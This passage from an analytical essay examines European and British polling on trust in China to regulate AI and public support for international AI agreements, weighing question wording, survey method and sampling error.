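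Respondents may also interpret the word "effectively" differently. One might think of whether Beijing can control its own companies, and another of whether its rules protect ordinary people from surveillance. An agreement would depend on Beijing's control over its companies and on whether it would want to keep its word, which Pew didn't ask about. Its willingness matters because a government that can shut down a laboratory can also protect one that is breaking the rules.

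The figures are also getting old. Pew interviewed Europeans between January and April 2025, and in the following year the share of Spaniards with a favourable view of China rose by 17 points. In all 25 countries surveyed, people who like China were more likely to trust it on AI, so Spanish trust has probably risen above 31%, though it is unknown by how much.

### Comparing Britain with the United States

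Pew asked Americans the same question in March 2025, so the wording and dates are close enough for a comparison. In Britain, 24% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 13% in the United States.

Sampling error is easy to rule out. The American sample had 3,605 people. Pew's samples elsewhere averaged about 1,180, so 1,000 is a cautious guess for Britain. The margin of error on the difference is then:

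1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000 + 0.13 × 0.87/3,605) = 2.9 points

With a design effect of 2 in both countries, it would be 4.1 points. The gap is well outside either margin.

The method of interviewing is a more serious problem. Pew's British respondents answered by telephone, while its American respondents all belong to a panel that answers mainly online. In Pew's 2020 test of the two methods, favourable views of China were eight points lower online and unfavourable views 13 points higher. If the AI question is affected equally, here is how much of the gap would remain:

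| | UK, phone | US, mainly online | Gap | Possible effect of method | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust China on AI | 24% | 13% | 11 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Distrust China on AI | 62% | 76% | 14 points | 13 points | 1 point |

Almost none of the gap remains, and three points is within the margin of error. The correction is rough because it comes from a different question asked five years earlier, and people may feel less need to be polite about China's AI rules than about China itself. But it is enough to make it unsafe to claim that Britons trust China on AI more than Americans do. An eight-point correction would still leave most of the 30-point gap between Hungary and the United States.

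Politeness on the phone might raise the trust people express in both China and their own country, so comparing the two answers partly avoids the problem. By that measure, Britons and Americans look almost the same. Britons were 33 points more likely to trust their own country than China on AI, and Americans 31 points.

Poles and Swedes interviewed by phone trusted China about as little as Americans surveyed online. If the survey method affects answers as much as it did in 2020, Poles and Swedes may trust China less than Americans do. It is therefore wrong to assume that Europeans in general would be easier to persuade than Americans.

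### Questions about AI talks and limits

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which caused an argument. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) describes how the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider the invitation. The polling company Savanta asked 2,060 people across the UK how important it was for each of seven countries to attend. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reports that 73% thought it important for China to attend and 14% did not.

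This is good evidence that most Britons accepted *talks* that included China, at a time when only about a quarter of them viewed the country favourably. At least some of those who wanted China there must have disliked it. But the other answers make the result a little less impressive. Support was 78% for including the United States and 63% even for Brazil, which few people think of as an AI power, only ten points below China. Many respondents apparently wanted any large country to attend.

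The question also didn't mention any objections, such as the argument that China might use the summit to learn about Western technology or might slow the allies down. People may also have answered "important" for different reasons, some because they hoped for cooperation with China and others because they wanted to confront a country they considered dangerous.

British polls on stricter limits come mainly from ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. In its YouGov poll of 18–19 October 2023, 78% of Britons supported a global watchdog to regulate AI development and 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI, according to *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence and 71% favoured a licensing system.

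The watchdog is the closest of these to a binding agreement. A global watchdog would presumably cover China, but supporters might picture it inspecting American companies or assume that Western governments would run it. They could change their minds on hearing that Chinese officials would help run it and could inspect British laboratories. The other ControlAI results concern limits that Britain could adopt alone.

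Other international research is broader still. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned a survey in nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports widespread support for safety testing, which companies can do without any agreement between governments. In *What does the public think about AI*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reviews the polling and concludes that people generally support international governance but that attitudes to AI differ notably between countries.

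None of these polls includes a question on whether Europeans would support an AI agreement that binds China. The 73% can support a claim about inviting China to talks, and the 78% can support a claim about wanting some kind of international oversight, but the two together do not show support for a treaty with Beijing.

Public First, a British research company, did ask about a trade-off involving China. In its 2024 report, 43% of UK adults preferred responsible AI development even if countries like China took the lead, while 39% preferred to stay at the technological frontier. The disagreement cut across parties and age groups. Like the American trade-off questions that put the lead at risk, this one is about a unilateral slowdown, and it also divided people almost evenly, with 52% of those who chose a side preferring responsible development.

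Britain is behind both the United States and China in AI, so a Briton can support a slowdown without giving up first place, although British companies and researchers might fall further behind. In principle, Europeans therefore have less to lose from caution. The near-even split suggests that many Britons still see a downside, perhaps because they identify with an American lead or want a successful AI industry at home.

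### What Europeans know

Europeans vary as much in their familiarity with AI as in their views of China. In Pew's 2025 survey, 52% of French adults and 51% of Germans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 41% in Britain, 34% in Greece and Poland, and 30% in Spain. Another 17% of Greeks and 14% of Spaniards had heard nothing. Greece and Spain are also the two European countries where China is now most popular. Young Spaniards are both better informed about AI and warmer towards China than their elders, so this pattern doesn't show that ignorance of AI makes people like China. But since relatively few Spaniards have heard a lot about AI, campaigners should be careful about counting Spanish goodwill towards China as support for a technical agreement.

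Having heard a lot about AI is a low standard for being informed. In Savanta's poll, 26% of Britons said they knew what AI was and could explain it, and 65% said they knew but couldn't confidently explain it. Probably few people in either group have thought about how inspectors would measure the computing power in a Chinese data centre.

Most people don't think first of the risks that an agreement would address either. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that, in the week of the Bletchley summit, 18% of Britons said AI made them think first of risks to humanity's survival, while half said they thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. People may still favour limits on dangerous systems when a pollster raises the subject, but a government that presented an agreement as protection against extinction would be appealing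 to a concern that few people think of first.

### How wording moves British answers

Figures for British trust in the government to handle AI vary widely between polls. In early 2025, Pew found that 57% of Britons trusted the UK to regulate AI effectively. In December that year, only 18% expressed any trust in the UK government's ability to control AI, according to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI and the messages that change them. In 2023, Savanta found that 38% trusted the government to limit AI's risks.

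Some of this difference may be a real loss of trust, because the Labour government became very unpopular in 2025. But "the UK" can include courts, regulators and future governments, whereas "the UK government" makes people think of the ministers they dislike. "Control" also sounds harder than "regulate", and Pew's respondents were speaking to an interviewer. Britons' trust in their own country can differ by 39 points between polls, so their 24% trust in China probably also depends on how the question is asked. A question about "the Chinese Communist Party" might well produce a lower figure than Pew's question about "China".

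Diffusion also ran a split-sample experiment with YouGov respondents on how important they thought it was for Britain to have its own AI, often called "AI sovereignty". An argument about dependence on the United States raised support by ten points, and one about competition from China raised it by two. The survey had an effective sample of 2,774. If Diffusion divided it equally between a control group and the two arguments, the margin of error on each change would be about ±4.6 points, so the argument about the United States clearly raised support, but the one about China may have had no effect on average.

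That small average conceals a large difference between parties. The table shows the share who called AI sovereignty "extremely important".

| | Baseline | After the argument about China | After the argument about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform UK supporters | 24.1% | 47.5% | – |
| Green supporters | 12.1% | 13.2% | 28.5% |

Reform UK is a right-wing populist party. Each group included about 200 Reform supporters, so the 23-point rise has a margin of error of about ±9 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Diffusion concludes that the argument about China polarises voters and even puts off some Green supporters.

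The experiment shows that mentioning China can shift one party's supporters a long way while barely changing the national total, so a British poll on an AI agreement should report results by party. The experiment doesn't measure support for an agreement, and people can want British AI while also wanting limits on everyone's AI. A campaign that relied on fear of China might persuade Reform voters to support national investment in AI without making them any keener on a treaty.

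### Whether European answers last

The best British trend data come from a tracker by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25. Diffusion describes its figure of 85% as "the latest point" in the same trend, but that figure comes from a question that offered a choice between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, which only 10% preferred. The tracker's ten-point rise is good evidence of growing support, but the further 13 points may come entirely from the difference in wording.

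ControlAI's results could be misread in a similar way because the wording changed. In 2023, 60% supported "preventing" superintelligent AI, and in 2025, 73% supported "halting the quick development" of superintelligence. Opinion may have hardened, but a person could easily support the 2025 policy, which sounds like a delay, and still reject prevention.

Views of China have changed enough that a poll can go out of date within a year. Favourable views in Italy rose from 31% in 2022 to 45% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. European leaders have also disagreed publicly about how to deal with Beijing, so supporters of different parties could hear quite different messages about an agreement. None of the European polls described here repeats a question about an AI agreement or tracks the same people's views of one over time.

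### Parties to an agreement or bystanders

European support for an agreement could mean support for joining it or only for the United States and China signing it. If the European Union or Britain joined, European companies would have to accept the agreement's limits and European governments would have to admit inspectors. If only the United States and China signed, Europeans would gain some protection without giving up much. Support for that kind of deal would therefore be weak evidence that Europeans would accept the same terms themselves.

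Many Europeans doubt that the EU could negotiate as an equal. Decode39 reports that 46% of EU citizens in ECFR's November 2025 poll did not think the EU was strong enough to deal on equal terms with the United States or China, up from 42% a year earlier. These respondents seem to expect the EU to be a bystander, but they may not want it to be, and some may support a stronger EU because they think it is weak.

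Polls also suggest that Europeans want a part in negotiating AI limits. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe’s Call for Greater Independence* (2026) finds that 73% of EU citizens want the Union to "go its own way" after its long partnership with Washington, up from 63% two years earlier. It finds no matching movement towards China. In Germany, the share who see the United States as a partner in dealing with China fell from 49% to 31% in a year, according to Koerber Stiftung research cited by The Star. People with these views would probably be reluctant to let Washington negotiate AI limits for them. In Britain, 76% told Savanta that hosting the Bletchley summit was important, which suggests that people liked the role of convener, though hosting a two-day meeting is a small commitment.

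Europeans who want to be represented in negotiations may disagree about who should represent them. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trust the EU to regulate AI, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians do. In Germany, 43% of people who favour the far-right Alternative for Germany trust the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. An agreement signed in Brussels could therefore get drawn into existing arguments about the EU, regardless of its terms on China.

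European countries might have to bear some of the burden of a US–China agreement even if they didn't join it. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors could visit American missile bases in Britain and Italy, although neither country was a party. American AI companies use data centres in Europe, so a US–China agreement with serious verification could bring Chinese inspectors to Ireland or Sweden. Swedes are among the Europeans most hostile to China, and these pollsters did not ask them about such inspections.
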